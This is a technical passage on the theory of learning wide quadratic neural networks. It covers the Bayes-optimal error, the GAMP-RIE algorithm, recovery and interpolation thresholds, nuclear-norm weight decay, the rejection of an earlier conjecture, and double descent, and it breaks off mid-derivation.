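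The nuclear norm makes the error depend on the rest of the spectrum. We can see why from a single eigenvalue with a noisy estimate $r\ge0$. With a linear penalty, we minimise $(s-r)^2+2\tau s$ over $s\ge0$ and get $\max(r-\tau,0)$. With a squared penalty, we minimise $(s-r)^2+\tau s^2$ and get $r/(1+\tau)$. If $\tau=0.5$, estimates of 0.2, 0.3 and 3 become 0, 0 and 2.5 under the linear penalty, and about 0.13, 0.2 and 2 under the squared one. The linear penalty sets small values to zero, while the squared penalty shrinks every value by the same factor. Weight decay on a wide student can therefore set noisy estimates of a narrow teacher's zero eigenvalues to zero, whereas ridge regression always leaves some of the noise.

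## How many examples the best possible student needs

The Bayes-optimal student knows everything about the teacher except its weights, and no training method can achieve a lower error. In Maillard and colleagues' error formula for the quadratic activation, the labels amount to a noisy copy of the feature matrix $S^*$, and the optimal student removes as much of the noise as the teacher's spectrum allows.

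Let $E$ be half the mean squared difference between student and teacher, which equals $\lVert \hat S-S^*\rVert_F^2/d$ for a student with feature matrix $\hat S$. For a teacher with Gaussian weights, the best guess without data has $E=1$.

### The labels as a noisy copy of the feature matrix

Suppose the student already has an estimate $\hat S$ with error $E$ and receives $n$ new examples. Its prediction for label $i$ is $\mathrm{Tr}[X_i\hat S]$, and the residual is

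$$r_i=y_i-\mathrm{Tr}[X_i\hat S]=\mathrm{Tr}[X_i(S^*-\hat S)]+\sqrt\Delta\,z_i$$

with variance $2E+\Delta$. To turn the residuals into a correction of the matrix, the student can multiply each $X_i$ by its residual and add up the results. For any fixed symmetric matrix $M$, the average of $\mathrm{Tr}[X_iM]\,X_i$ is $2M/d$. Since $n=\alpha d^2$, the matrix

$$R=\hat S+\frac{1}{2\alpha d}\sum_{i=1}^n r_iX_i$$

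equals $S^*$ on average. Its off-diagonal entries fluctuate with variance $(2E+\Delta)/(4\alpha d)$. So $R$ behaves like $S^*+s\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix whose eigenvalues follow the semicircle law, and

$$s^2=\frac{2E+\Delta}{4\alpha}$$

More examples lower the noise level $s$. So does a better starting estimate, because it leaves smaller residuals.

### Removing the noise

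The student now has to estimate $S^*$ from $R$. The teacher's eigenvectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so the student has no reason to prefer other eigenvectors to those of $R$. It can only change the eigenvalues. Joël Bun and colleagues worked out the best change in 2016. If $\rho_s$ is the spectral density of $R$, each eigenvalue $\lambda$ becomes

$$\lambda-2s^2h(\lambda),\qquad h(\lambda)=\int\frac{\rho_s(x)}{\lambda-x}\,dx$$

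where the integral leaves out a vanishing interval around $x=\lambda$, symmetric about it. Noise makes the eigenvalues of a matrix repel each other, and $h(\lambda)$ measures the net push that all the others exert on $\lambda$.

If $R$ is pure noise, then $h(\lambda)=\lambda/(2s^2)$ and the rule sets every eigenvalue to zero, as it should. If $S^*$ has a single nonzero eigenvalue $\theta>s$, then $R$ has an eigenvalue at $\theta+s^2/\theta$, outside the semicircle, and the rule returns $\theta-s^2/\theta$. With $\theta=3$ and $s=1$, the eigenvalue of $R$ is 3.33 and the rule returns 2.67. This estimate is below the true value because the eigenvector of $R$ is only partly aligned with the teacher's. The squared cosine of the angle between them is $1-s^2/\theta^2\approx0.89$, and $3\times0.89=2.67$. If $\theta\le s$, no eigenvalue of $R$ emerges from the semicircle and the student learns nothing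 about $\theta$.

The error left after this step has a compact form. Using $R$ itself as the estimate would give an error of $s^2$. The optimal estimate is the posterior mean given $R$, so its remaining error is uncorrelated with the correction it made, and the two add up to $s^2$. The average squared correction is $4s^4\int\rho_sh^2$, and a standard identity turns $\int\rho_sh^2$ into $(\pi^2/3)\int\rho_s^3$. Hence

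$$E=s^2-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}s^4\int\rho_s(x)^3\,dx$$

The integral of the cubed density is large when eigenvalues cluster. So at the same noise level, a teacher whose eigenvalues take only a few distinct values is easier to recover from a noisy copy than one whose eigenvalues are spread out.

### The error formula

The noise level depends on the error, and the error depends on the noise level. Combining the two relations gives the result of Maillard and colleagues:

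$$1-2\alpha+\frac{\Delta}{2s^2}=\frac{4\pi^2s^2}{3}\int\rho_s(x)^3\,dx,\qquad E=2\alpha s^2-\frac\Delta2$$

One solves the first equation for $s$ and inserts it into the second. The density $\rho_s$ is the free convolution of the teacher's spectral density with a semicircle of radius $2s$. For a teacher with Gaussian weights, the function $g(z)=\int\rho_s(x)/(z-x)\,dx$ solves

$$z=\frac1g+s^2g+\frac{\kappa^*}{\sqrt{\kappa^*}-g}$$

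which is a cubic equation in $g$ for each $z$. The imaginary part of $g$ just above the real axis, divided by $-\pi$, is the density. A computer evaluates the whole learning curve quickly.

The formula simplifies for a very wide teacher. As $\kappa^*$ grows, the eigenvalue distribution of $S^*$ approaches a semicircle of variance 1 around its mean $\sqrt{\kappa^*}$. Adding noise gives a semicircle of variance $1+s^2$, and the right-hand side of the formula becomes $s^2/(1+s^2)$. With noiseless labels the solution is $E=1-2\alpha$. Ridge regression that shrinks towards $\sqrt{\kappa^*}\,I$ instead of zero has the same error, so knowing the full spectrum of such a teacher does not reduce the error below what is possible by knowing only its mean.

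With noisy labels, the error declines smoothly and reaches zero only as $\alpha\to\infty$. For large $\alpha$, the formula gives a mean squared error $2E$ of about $\Delta\,p/n$, where $p$ is the number of free parameters in the feature matrix. This is the classical rate for fitting $p$ parameters to noisy data. With ten labels per parameter, for example, the error is about a tenth of the noise variance.

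### The recovery threshold and the number of free parameters

Without label noise, the error reaches zero at a finite sample ratio. At that point $s\to0$, and the formula requires

$$1-2\alpha=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{4\pi^2s^2}{3}\int\rho_s(x)^3\,dx$$

Take a teacher with $\kappa^*<1$. Weak noise spreads its zero eigenvalues, a fraction $1-\kappa^*$ of the total, into a semicircular hump of radius $2s\sqrt{1-\kappa^*}$. As $s$ shrinks, the hump becomes taller and narrower, and its contribution to the right-hand side tends to $(1-\kappa^*)^2$. The nonzero eigenvalues keep a bounded density, so the factor $s^2$ removes their contribution. When $\kappa^*>1$ there are no zero eigenvalues, and the limit is 0. The recovery threshold is therefore

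$$\alpha_{\text{rec}}=\begin{cases}\kappa^*-\dfrac{\kappa^{*2}}2&\text{if }\kappa^*\le1\\[2mm]\dfrac12&\text{if }\kappa^*\ge1\end{cases}$$

Counting parameters gives the same number. The teacher has $m^*d$ weights, but mixing its neurons by an orthogonal $m^*\times m^*$ matrix leaves the feature matrix unchanged. Such a matrix has $m^*(m^*-1)/2$ free parameters, which the student does not need. The rest is

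$$m^*d-\frac{m^*(m^*-1)}2\approx\Big(\kappa^*-\frac{\kappa^{*2}}2\Big)d^2$$

For $d=1000$ the count works out as follows.

| Teacher width $m^*$ | $\kappa^*$ | Weights | Mixings of neurons | Free parameters | $\alpha_{\text{rec}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 200,000 | 19,900 | 180,100 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 124,750 | 375,250 | 0.375 |
| 1000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 499,500 | 500,500 | 0.5 |

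At $m^*=d$ the count equals $d(d+1)/2$, the number of independent entries in a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix. Adding more neurons doesn't increase it, so the threshold stays at 1/2. For these wide teachers, solving a linear system for the entries of $S^*$ works as well as the optimal student. Knowing the teacher's structure helps when the teacher is narrow. With $d=1000$ and a teacher of width 200, the optimal student needs about 180,000 labels, while a student that treats the entries of $S^*$ as unrelated unknowns needs 500,500.

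Counting of this kind is a heuristic, and it gave too low a threshold for the perceptron with weights of $\pm1$. For the quadratic network, the count is exact to leading order.

The curves reach zero in different ways. Maillard and colleagues calculated the slope of $E$ against $\alpha$ just before the threshold:

$$\frac{dE}{d\alpha}=-2-\frac4{\kappa^*}+\frac{12}{1+\kappa^*}\quad(\kappa^*\le1),\qquad \frac{dE}{d\alpha}=-2+\frac2{\kappa^*}\quad(\kappa^*\ge1)$$

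The slope of the error curve just before the threshold is $-12$ for $\kappa^*=0.2$, $-2$ for $\kappa^*=0.5$ and 0 for $\kappa^*=1$. The average slope from the start of the curve to the threshold is about $-5.6$, $-2.7$ and $-2$, respectively. The student therefore learns most of a narrow teacher's structure late, and the error drops sharply just before the threshold. For a teacher with $m^*=d$, most of the improvement comes early and the remaining error falls slowly.

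### GAMP-RIE, an algorithm that attains the optimum

The formula describes a student that averages over every weight matrix compatible with the data, which is not something a computer can do directly. Maillard and colleagues therefore proposed an algorithm called GAMP-RIE. The name joins generalised approximate message passing with the rotationally invariant estimator, the technical term for the eigenvalue rule above. For Gaussian label noise, it starts from a random matrix and repeats three steps:

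1. Predict every label from the current estimate $\hat S$ and compute the residuals. Then add to each residual a multiple of the same example's residual from the previous round. The multiple is $2E_t/(\Delta+2E_{t-1})$, where $E_t$ is the error that the algorithm expects in round $t$.
2. Form the noisy copy $R$ from $\hat S$ and the residuals, as above, and compute its noise level $s^2=(2E_t+\Delta)/(4\alpha)$.
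3. Find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $R$, replace each eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $\lambda-2s^2h(\lambda)$, and take the result as the new $\hat S$.

The noisy copy has independent noise, as assumed earlier, only if the examples are new to the student. But the algorithm uses the same $n$ examples in every round, so $\hat S$ already depends on them. The extra term in the first step, a multiple of the old residual, cancels the effect of this dependence to leading order.

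One can calculate the algorithm's error without running it, because in each round the current error determines the noise level, which determines the next error. For a very wide teacher with noiseless labels and $\alpha=0.25$, the noise level is $s^2=2E$ and the next error is $s^2/(1+s^2)$. Starting from $E=1$, the error falls to 0.67, 0.57 and 0.53, and converges to 0.5, the Bayes-optimal value $1-2\alpha$.

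This agreement is general, because the algorithm stops changing exactly when $E$ and $s$ satisfy the two equations behind the optimal error. If these equations had several solutions, the algorithm would stop at the one with the largest error, even if the data allowed a smaller one. Maillard and colleagues found a single solution at every combination of parameters they tried. They also ran the algorithm at $\kappa^*=0.5$ in dimensions 100 and 200, with noiseless labels and with noise equivalent to $\Delta\approx0.26$. Averages over eight runs lay very close to the predicted curve. Gradient descent from a single random start reached about twice the optimal error on noiseless labels.

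Each round takes polynomial time. With $d=200$ and 15,000 labels, the largest step takes about 600 million multiplications. So in this model, every teacher that is learnable in principle also appears to be learnable efficiently. The evidence is strong but not a complete proof, because the solution's uniqueness has only been observed numerically, and the rigorous analysis of the algorithm covers Gaussian measurement matrices instead of the actual $X_i$. The algorithm also requires the teacher's spectral density and the noise level, which a user with real data would have to estimate.

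### Comparison with a single neuron

Learning a quadratic teacher with one neuron is the phase retrieval problem, where such a gap does exist. To compare the two settings, we take a teacher that is narrow but still extensive, with $\kappa^*$ close to zero, and measure the amount of data by the number of labels per weight, $\tilde\alpha=n/(m^*d)$.

All nonzero eigenvalues of $S^*$ are then close to $1/\sqrt{\kappa^*}$, and the rule for a single eigenvalue applies to each of them. They emerge from the noise when $1/\sqrt{\kappa^*}>s$. Before that happens the error is 1, so with noiseless labels $s^2=1/(2\alpha)$, and the condition becomes $\tilde\alpha>1/2$. Beyond this point, write $t=\kappa^*s^2$. Estimating the $m^*$ eigenvalues and their directions leaves an error $E=t(2-t)$, while the noise level requires $E=2\tilde\alpha t$. Together these give

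$$E=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\tilde\alpha\le\frac12\\4\tilde\alpha(1-\tilde\alpha)&\text{if }\frac12\le\tilde\alpha\le1\\0&\text{if }\tilde\alpha\ge1\end{cases}$$

With half a label per weight, the student has learned nothing beyond the average. With 0.75 labels per weight the error is 0.75, with 0.9 it is 0.36, and with one it is zero. Label noise raises the number of labels per weight needed for the first improvement to $\tilde\alpha=(1+\Delta/2)/2$.

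Maillard and colleagues derived the same curve from the opposite direction, starting with the formulas of Aubin and colleagues for a fixed number of neurons, with $n$ proportional to $d$, and then letting the number of neurons grow. The two calculations agree, so there is no abrupt change between a large fixed width and a small extensive one.

The thresholds 1/2 and 1 are the same as in phase retrieval, but the wide quadratic network no longer has the gap between 1 and the 1.13 that message passing needs with one neuron. Width alone does not remove such gaps, since message passing on the committee machine of sign neurons stays far from the optimum when there are many hidden neurons. In the quadratic network, however, a label from a wide teacher is nearly Gaussian, whereas a label from one neuron is the square of a single Gaussian number. The one-neuron label is a strongly nonlinear measurement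 of the weights, which a single linear estimate of the matrix does not capture.

### From the replica method to a theorem

The replica calculation yields more than the error. It gives the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, averaged over data and divided by $d^2$, which physicists call the free entropy. Up to a known term, this is minus the information that the labels carry about the teacher. In the notation above, and up to a constant, it is the maximum over $E$ of

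$$\min_{s>0}\left[\frac{E}{4s^2}+\frac12\log s-\frac12\iint\rho_s(x)\rho_s(y)\log|x-y|\,dx\,dy\right]-\frac\alpha2\log(\Delta+2E)$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $E$ and $s$ to zero gives back the two equations for the error. If these had several solutions, the Bayes-optimal error would come from the solution that maximises this expression.

The replica method offers no guarantee, so Maillard and colleagues also outlined a proof in three steps. They proved the last and left the first two as conjectures. Xu and colleagues completed the argument:

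- They replaced the matrices $X_i$ by Gaussian matrices $G_i$ through the mixtures $\cos(t)X_i+\sin(t)G_i$, and showed that the free entropy does not change in the limit as $t$ goes from 0 to $\pi/2$.
- They then moved continuously from the measurement problem to two simpler problems: a noisy copy of $S^*$, and $n$ separate estimates of single numbers. Choosing the noise levels along the way adaptively keeps the change in free entropy under control.
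- What remains is the free entropy of estimating a matrix from a noisy copy, for which a formula already existed.

The second step needs the similarity between $S^*$ and a random draw from the posterior to fluctuate very little. Xu and colleagues proved this with an inequality that requires the distribution of the teacher's eigenvalues to have a strictly convex potential (the function that confines the eigenvalues). At $\kappa^*=1$ the potential is linear, so the proof excludes this case, but they expect the restriction to be an artefact of the method.

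Their theorem also assumes some label noise, so it does not directly cover the noiseless curves. It still implies that recovery is possible above the threshold, because a student with noiseless labels can add a little noise to them and so do at least as well as a student with noisy labels, whose error above the threshold tends to zero as $\Delta\to0$. The claim that no student recovers the teacher below the threshold assumes that the formula also holds at $\Delta=0$.

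### Teachers with other spectra

Both equations keep the same form when the teacher's weights are not Gaussian. In general, $\rho_s$ is the free convolution of the teacher's spectral density with the semicircle, and the error without data is the variance of the teacher's eigenvalues instead of 1. Xu and colleagues proved this for feature matrices drawn from a rotation-invariant distribution with a convex potential. Their result also shows that about $d^2$ examples are enough to learn any noisy quadratic function, a question that Cui and colleagues had left open. Adding a constant and a linear term does not change this count, because both can be learned from far fewer than $d^2$ examples.

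Maillard and colleagues sketched the case of random readout weights. If the readouts $a$ are independent draws from a bounded distribution, the equation for $g$ becomes

$$z=\frac1g+s^2g+\kappa^*\,\mathbb{E}_a\!\left[\frac{a}{\sqrt{\kappa^*}-a\,g}\right]$$

Readouts of $\pm1$ with random signs make some eigenvalues negative. This changes the learning curve but not the recovery threshold, because the fraction of zero eigenvalues is still $1-\kappa^*$.

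The threshold calculation extends in the same way. Suppose groups of eigenvalues coincide, with group $j$ making up a fraction $p_j$ of the total, and the remaining eigenvalues are spread smoothly. Weak noise turns each group into a narrow hump that contributes $p_j^2$, so

$$\alpha_{\text{rec}}=\frac12\Big(1-\sum_jp_j^2\Big)$$

Parameter counting explains this too. Rotating the eigenvectors within a group leaves the matrix unchanged, which removes about $(p_jd)^2/2$ of the $d^2/2$ unknown angles. If all eigenvalues are equal, no unknown angles remain and the threshold is zero. If half of the eigenvalues are 1 and half are 3, the threshold is 1/4. The optimal student then needs half as many examples as it does for a full-rank teacher with Gaussian weights, even though this teacher also has full rank.

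## What a wide student trained with weight decay learns

Ordinary training uses only the labels and weight decay, without the optimal student's knowledge of the teacher. Erba and colleagues proved what empirical risk minimisation learns in this setting when the student is at least as wide as the input ($m\ge d$). Training then amounts to a convex problem for the matrix $S$ with a nuclear-norm penalty, and all global minima of the training loss give the same matrix $\hat S$.

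### A noisy teacher with every eigenvalue lowered

For large $d$, the learned matrix has the same spectrum and the same test error as

$$\hat S=\big(S^*+s\,\xi-\tau I\big)_+$$

Here $\xi$ is the same kind of Gaussian noise matrix as in the optimal student's noisy copy. The student thus learns the teacher's feature matrix plus random noise, with every eigenvalue lowered by $\tau$ and then, as the subscript indicates, the negative ones set to zero. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* states the result in this form, after deriving the same equations non-rigorously from the late stage of training.

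Two equations fix the noise level $s$ and the cut $\tau$. Let $\rho_s$ be the spectral density of $S^*+s\xi$, as before, and let $J$ be the mean squared eigenvalue of $\hat S$:

$$J(s,\tau)=\int_\tau^\infty\rho_s(x)\,(x-\tau)^2\,dx$$

With $\tilde\lambda=\lambda\sqrt\kappa$ and $Q^*$ the mean squared eigenvalue of the teacher, the equations are

$$4\alpha s-\frac{\tilde\lambda s}{\tau}=\partial_sJ(s,\tau)$$

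$$Q^*+\frac\Delta2+2\alpha s^2-\frac{\tilde\lambda s^2}{\tau}=J(s,\tau)-\tau\,\partial_\tau J(s,\tau)$$

Erba and colleagues write $\delta$ for $s$ and $\epsilon$ for $\tau/\tilde\lambda$. For every $\lambda>0$ the equations have exactly one solution, and half the mean squared test error is

$$E=2\alpha s^2-\frac\Delta2$$

Solving this for the noise level gives $s^2=(2E+\Delta)/(4\alpha)$, where $2E+\Delta$ is the student's mean squared error on a fresh noisy label. The same relation holds for the optimal student. Given the first equation, the second means that comparing $\hat S$ directly with $S^*$ gives the same error $E$.

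The first equation determines the cut:

$$\tau=\frac{\tilde\lambda}{4\alpha\,(1-p/n)},\qquad \frac{p}{d^2}=\frac{\partial_sJ(s,\tau)}{4s}$$

The number $p$ measures how many parameters the student effectively fits to the labels. It is a sum over all pairs of eigenvalues of $S^*+s\xi$, including each eigenvalue paired with itself. A pair contributes 1 if both eigenvalues lie above $\tau$, 0 if both lie below, and $(x-\tau)/(x-y)$ if $x$ lies above and $y$ below. When data are plentiful, $p/n$ is small and the cut is $\tilde\lambda/(4\alpha)$. When $p$ is close to $n$, even very weak weight decay produces a sizeable cut.

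The ratio $p/n$ also relates training error to test error. The mean squared error on the training labels is $(2E+\Delta)(1-p/n)^2$, so a student with $p$ close to $n$ fits its training set almost perfectly, even if its error on new inputs is large.

Suppose a teacher has 60 neurons in dimension 300, so that $\kappa^*=0.2$. If a student with 300 neurons trains on about 26,000 of its noiseless labels with $\lambda\approx0.032$, the equations give $s\approx0.1$ and $\tau\approx0.1$.

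The teacher has 240 zero eigenvalues and 60 between 0.68 and 4.68. The noise spreads the zeros over the interval from $-0.18$ to $0.18$. Lowering every eigenvalue by 0.1 removes about 201 of these and leaves 39 spurious eigenvalues, all below 0.08. The teacher's 60 nonzero eigenvalues end up about 0.1 too low.

The error is about 0.0058. Of this, 0.0036 comes from noise in the part of the matrix that involves the teacher's 60 directions, 0.0020 from lowering the teacher's eigenvalues, and 0.0002 from spurious eigenvalues. The student effectively fits 19,000 parameters, and its mean squared error on the training labels is 7% of its error on fresh labels.

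### How the proof works

Erba and colleagues first add a small penalty on the squared entries of $S$ and remove it at the end. With this penalty, the matrix problem has exactly one minimiser, so every global minimum of the network's loss must produce that matrix, however many neurons the student has.

The proof then replaces the measurement matrices $X_i$ with Gaussian matrices, using the gradual mixing that Xu and colleagues applied to the optimal student. This does not change the minimum loss in the limit. To get the test error, one can add a small multiple of another quantity, such as $\mathrm{Tr}[SS^*]$, to the loss. The derivative of the minimum loss with respect to the coefficient equals that quantity at the minimiser. Because the problem is convex, if the minimum losses agree in the limit, so do their derivatives.

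The problem is now a regression with Gaussian measurements, whose unknowns are the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of $S$. The penalty acts on eigenvalues, so it does not split into one term per entry. Erba and colleagues give an approximate message passing algorithm that can handle such a penalty. Like GAMP-RIE, it forms a noisy copy of the teacher in each round and then changes the copy's eigenvalues. Because the penalty is a nuclear norm, the algorithm subtracts a constant from each eigenvalue and sets negative results to zero.

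Two known facts about such algorithms finish the proof. A fixed point of the algorithm solves the convex problem, and one can calculate the statistics of the algorithm's estimates exactly in each round. Starting the algorithm from its predicted fixed point therefore leads to the minimiser, which must have the predicted statistics given by the two equations above.

The theorem requires $\lambda>0$, while the thresholds below are for the limit $\lambda\to 0$. Erba and colleagues derive these thresholds by expanding the equations, but do not fully prove every step.

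### Simulations

Erba and colleagues tested the theorem on teachers with $\kappa^*=0.2$, drawing 16 random teachers and training sets for each setting. With noiseless labels in dimension 300, they ran plain gradient descent for 10,000 steps from small random weights. The test errors matched the theory closely, even where they were very small.

With label noise $\Delta=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.02$, results from LBFGS, an optimiser that also uses the curvature of the loss, followed the predicted curve in dimension 300. Results from a general convex solver applied to the matrix problem followed it in dimensions 50 and 100, so the limit of large $d$ is already a good description at $d=50$. The singular values of the trained weights, from 16 runs in dimension 400, also followed the predicted density.

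### Two thresholds for random teachers

With few examples, many matrices without negative eigenvalues fit the labels exactly. As the weight decay $\lambda$ tends to zero, the penalty selects the fit with the smallest trace, $p$ approaches $n$, and the cut $\tau$ stays positive. With many examples, at most one such matrix fits, and $\tau$ goes to zero along with $\lambda$. The interpolation threshold separates the two cases and lies where $p=n$ at $\tau=0$.

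Counting pairs of eigenvalues gives the largest $\alpha$ at which a wide student can fit its training labels. For purely random labels, the noise dominates the teacher's signal and the eigenvalues are distributed symmetrically around zero. A pair $(x,y)$ and its mirror image $(-x,-y)$ then together count as one parameter, so each pair counts as one half on average. There are about $d^2/2$ pairs and therefore about $d^2/4$ parameters, so a wide student can fit random labels up to $\alpha=1/4$.

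For a Gaussian teacher with $\kappa^*\le1$ and label noise tending to zero, the same rule applies only to the $(1-\kappa^*)d$ eigenvalues around zero. Pairs among them count one half, and pairs that include a teacher eigenvalue count one:

$$\alpha_{\text{inter}}=\frac12-\frac{(1-\kappa^*)^2}4=\frac{1+2\kappa^*-\kappa^{*2}}4$$

For $\kappa^*\ge1$ the threshold is $1/2$. As the label noise increases, the threshold falls towards $1/4$, its value for random labels. Ridge regression on the products $x_jx_k$ has a threshold of $1/2$ for every teacher.

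With noiseless labels, the student can find the teacher before the interpolation threshold, because the teacher may be the fit with the smallest trace. To locate this recovery threshold, consider small $s$ and write the cut as $\tau=c\,s\sqrt{1-\kappa^*}$, which measures it against the width of the noise around zero. The error is then

$$E\approx s^2\left[\kappa^*(2-\kappa^*)+\kappa^*(1-\kappa^*)c^2+(1-\kappa^*)^2\int_c^2(x-c)^2\rho_{\text{sc}}(x)\,dx\right]$$

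where $\rho_{\text{sc}}$ is the semicircle density between $-2$ and $2$. The three terms are the same three contributions as in the example above: noise in the teacher's directions, the lowering of the teacher's eigenvalues, and spurious eigenvalues that survive the cut.

Noiseless labels also require $E=2\alpha s^2$. So the error reaches zero where $2\alpha$ equals the bracket, and the first equation selects the value of $c$ that makes the bracket smallest:

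$$\alpha_{\text{ERM}}=\frac12\min_{c\ge0}\Big[\ \cdots\ \Big],\qquad \kappa^*c=(1-\kappa^*)\int_c^2(x-c)\,\rho_{\text{sc}}(x)\,dx$$

This is equivalent to the formula in Corollary 1 of Erba and colleagues, which agrees with earlier work on matrix recovery, including a 2013 paper by David Donoho, Matan Gavish and Andrea Montanari. Half of the first term in the bracket is $\kappa^*-\kappa^{*2}/2$, the recovery threshold that Maillard and colleagues found for the optimal student. The other two terms come from using the same cut for every eigenvalue, which raises the threshold. Since the bracket is already at its minimum, tuning the weight decay cannot lower the threshold.

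| $\kappa^*$ | Optimal student recovers the teacher | Wide student recovers the teacher | Only one fit remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.255 |
| 0.2 | 0.180 | 0.256 | 0.340 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.422 | 0.438 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For $\kappa^*=0.2$, the bracket is smallest at $c\approx0.657$. With $d=300$, the optimal student needs about 16,200 examples, the wide student 23,000, and interpolation ends at 30,600. The feature matrix has about 45,000 distinct entries.

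Between 16,200 and 23,000 examples, the data determine the teacher in principle, but weight decay leads the student to a wrong matrix with a smaller trace. Between 23,000 and 30,600, infinitely many matrices fit the labels, and weight decay selects the teacher among them. Beyond 30,600, the student finds the teacher without weight decay, because no other matrix fits the labels.

The gap between recovery and interpolation is largest for narrow teachers. At $\kappa^*=0.01$, the wide student recovers the teacher with less than a tenth of the examples needed to rule out every other fit.

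The same numbers reappear when the labels are noisy and there are many of them. The noise level is then $s^2\approx\Delta/(4\alpha)$, and inserting this into the error gives

$$2E\approx\Delta\,\frac{N}{n}$$

For the teacher with 60 neurons, $N$ is 16,200 for the optimal student, 23,000 for a wide student with the best weight decay, 30,600 for a wide student without weight decay, and 45,000 for unpenalized linear regression on the products $x_jx_k$. With 900,000 labels and $\Delta=0.5$, their mean squared errors are about 0.009, 0.013, 0.017 and 0.025, respectively.

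### An earlier conjecture

Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová (2020), in *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions*, had proposed a smaller number of examples. They studied wide students trained without weight decay on noiseless labels, and asked when the teacher's matrix is the only one without negative eigenvalues that fits the labels. For a teacher with one neuron, they proved that when $d$ is large, other fits almost certainly exist up to $n=2d$. For larger $n$, the probability that the teacher is the only fit stays above zero as $d$ grows.

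For wider teachers with $m^*<d$, they started from the $d(d+1)/2$ distinct entries of a symmetric matrix. In the $d-m^*$ directions that the teacher ignores, they took the ban on negative eigenvalues to remove $(d-m^*)(d-m^*-1)/2$ of these. This leaves

$$n_c=d(m^*+1)-\frac{m^*(m^*+1)}2$$

They described the argument as nonrigorous. At extensive width, $n_c/d^2$ tends to $\kappa^*-\kappa^{*2}/2$, exactly the threshold of the optimal student. The conjecture thus implies that fitting the data without weight decay works as well as the best possible method. This is wrong because, under the conjecture, banning negative eigenvalues accounts for nearly all of the entries in the ignored directions, while the pair count above shows that the ban accounts for only about half of them.

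Erba and colleagues reject the conjecture for teachers of extensive width because the value it gives can fall below the threshold for random labels. At $\kappa^*=0.2$ it gives 0.18, while the random-label threshold is 1/4. The conflict follows from a geometric fact that Antoine Maillard and Afonso Bandeira studied in 2023. Up to $n=d^2/4$, an ellipsoid centred at the origin can pass through $n$ random Gaussian points, at least approximately. Such an ellipsoid corresponds to a nonzero matrix $S_0$ with no negative eigenvalues that satisfies $x_i^\top S_0x_i=\mathrm{Tr}\,S_0$ at every training input. A centred quadratic network with this matrix outputs zero on the whole training set, so $S^*+S_0$ fits the labels as well as $S^*$ does.

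This objection does not apply directly to the network of Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, which uses plain squares without centring. There, $S_0$ adds a constant to every output, so $S^*+S_0$ no longer fits. But the conjecture still fails. With $d=300$, $m^*=60$ and 20,000 labels, which is more than the conjectured 16,200 but fewer than the 23,000 that weight decay needs, some matrix $S_1$ fits the centred labels with a smaller trace than the teacher's, while $S^*+S_0$ fits them with a larger trace. Some weighted average of the two has exactly the teacher's trace, so it also fits the uncentred labels, and in general it differs from $S^*$.

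Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that gradient descent agreed with their conjectured formula, but they tested only $d=4$, 8 and 16. For $d=16$ and $m^*=4$, their formula gives 70 examples, while the large-$d$ formula for recovery with weight decay, which should also apply to fits with plain squares, gives about 75. Their estimate of the threshold for a single-neuron teacher in dimension 16 was uncertain by about 4 examples either way, so simulations of this size could hardly distinguish the two formulas. The refutation concerns teachers whose width grows with $d$, and their theorem about a single neuron still stands.

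### The double-descent peak

With noisy labels and weak weight decay, more data can make the student worse. As the training set grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak, then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. In the curves that Erba and colleagues calculated for $\kappa^*=0.2$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the peak becomes sharp as $\lambda$ decreases. It occurs at the interpolation threshold, where the student can only just fit all the labels, including their noise.

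The mechanism is easiest to see in a student with at least $d$ neurons of readout $+1$ and $d$ of readout $-1$, which can represent any symmetric matrix. Without weight decay, and with more than $d^2/2$ examples, this student learns $S^*+s\xi$ and cuts nothing. Its error is therefore $E=s^2$, and combining this with $s^2=(2E+\Delta)/(4\alpha)$ gives

$$E=\frac{\Delta}{4\alpha-2}$$

The error is $\Delta/2$ at $\alpha=1$, rises to $2.5\,\Delta$ at $\alpha=0.6$, and diverges at $\alpha=1/2$. Errors in the matrix enlarge the residuals, which add more noise to the matrix, and at $\alpha=1/2$ this feedback grows without bound.

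When all readouts are $+1$, setting negative eigenvalues to zero weakens the feedback. If $s$ is very large, the noise dominates the teacher and half the eigenvalues are negative, so the error is only about $s^2/2$. The relation $s^2/2=2\alpha s^2-\Delta/2$ has a finite solution whenever $\alpha>1/4$. Since the interpolation threshold lies above $1/4$ at any finite noise level, the peak has a finite height. Setting $\tau=0$ and $p=n$ in the two equations gives its position and height.

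In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, simulations of gradient descent averaged over 10 runs follow the predicted curves almost exactly. Stronger weight decay lowers the peak. At a fixed weight decay, there is no peak when label noise is small, but the exact conditions for a peak are unknown.

### Very narrow teachers

The harm from a uniform cut is easiest to see when the teacher is much narrower than the input. Let $\kappa^*$ tend to zero, with $\tilde\alpha=n/(m^*d)$ again the number of labels per teacher weight. Let $u=\sqrt{\kappa^*}\,s$ be the noise level relative to the teacher's eigenvalues, which are all close to $1/\sqrt{\kappa^*}$.

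Nearly all eigenvalues of the noisy matrix now belong to the noise, which extends up to $2s$. Even a small fraction of them would outnumber the teacher's. The vanishing weight decay therefore places the cut at the edge of the noise, $\tau=2s$. A teacher eigenvalue emerges from the noise when $u<1$, as it does for the optimal student, and it appears at $(1+u^2)/\sqrt{\kappa^*}$. After the cut it is

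$$\frac{1+u^2-2u}{\sqrt{\kappa^*}}=\frac{(1-u)^2}{\sqrt{\kappa^*}}$$

For a teacher eigenvalue of 3 under noise of strength $s=1$, where the optimal rule returns 2.67, the cut returns 1.33.

The squared cosine between the learned direction and the true one is $1-u^2$. The error is therefore

$$E=1-2(1-u^2)(1-u)^2+(1-u)^4=6u^2-8u^3+3u^4$$

With noiseless labels, $E$ must also equal $2\tilde\alpha u^2$. Solving for $u$ gives the formula of Erba and colleagues:

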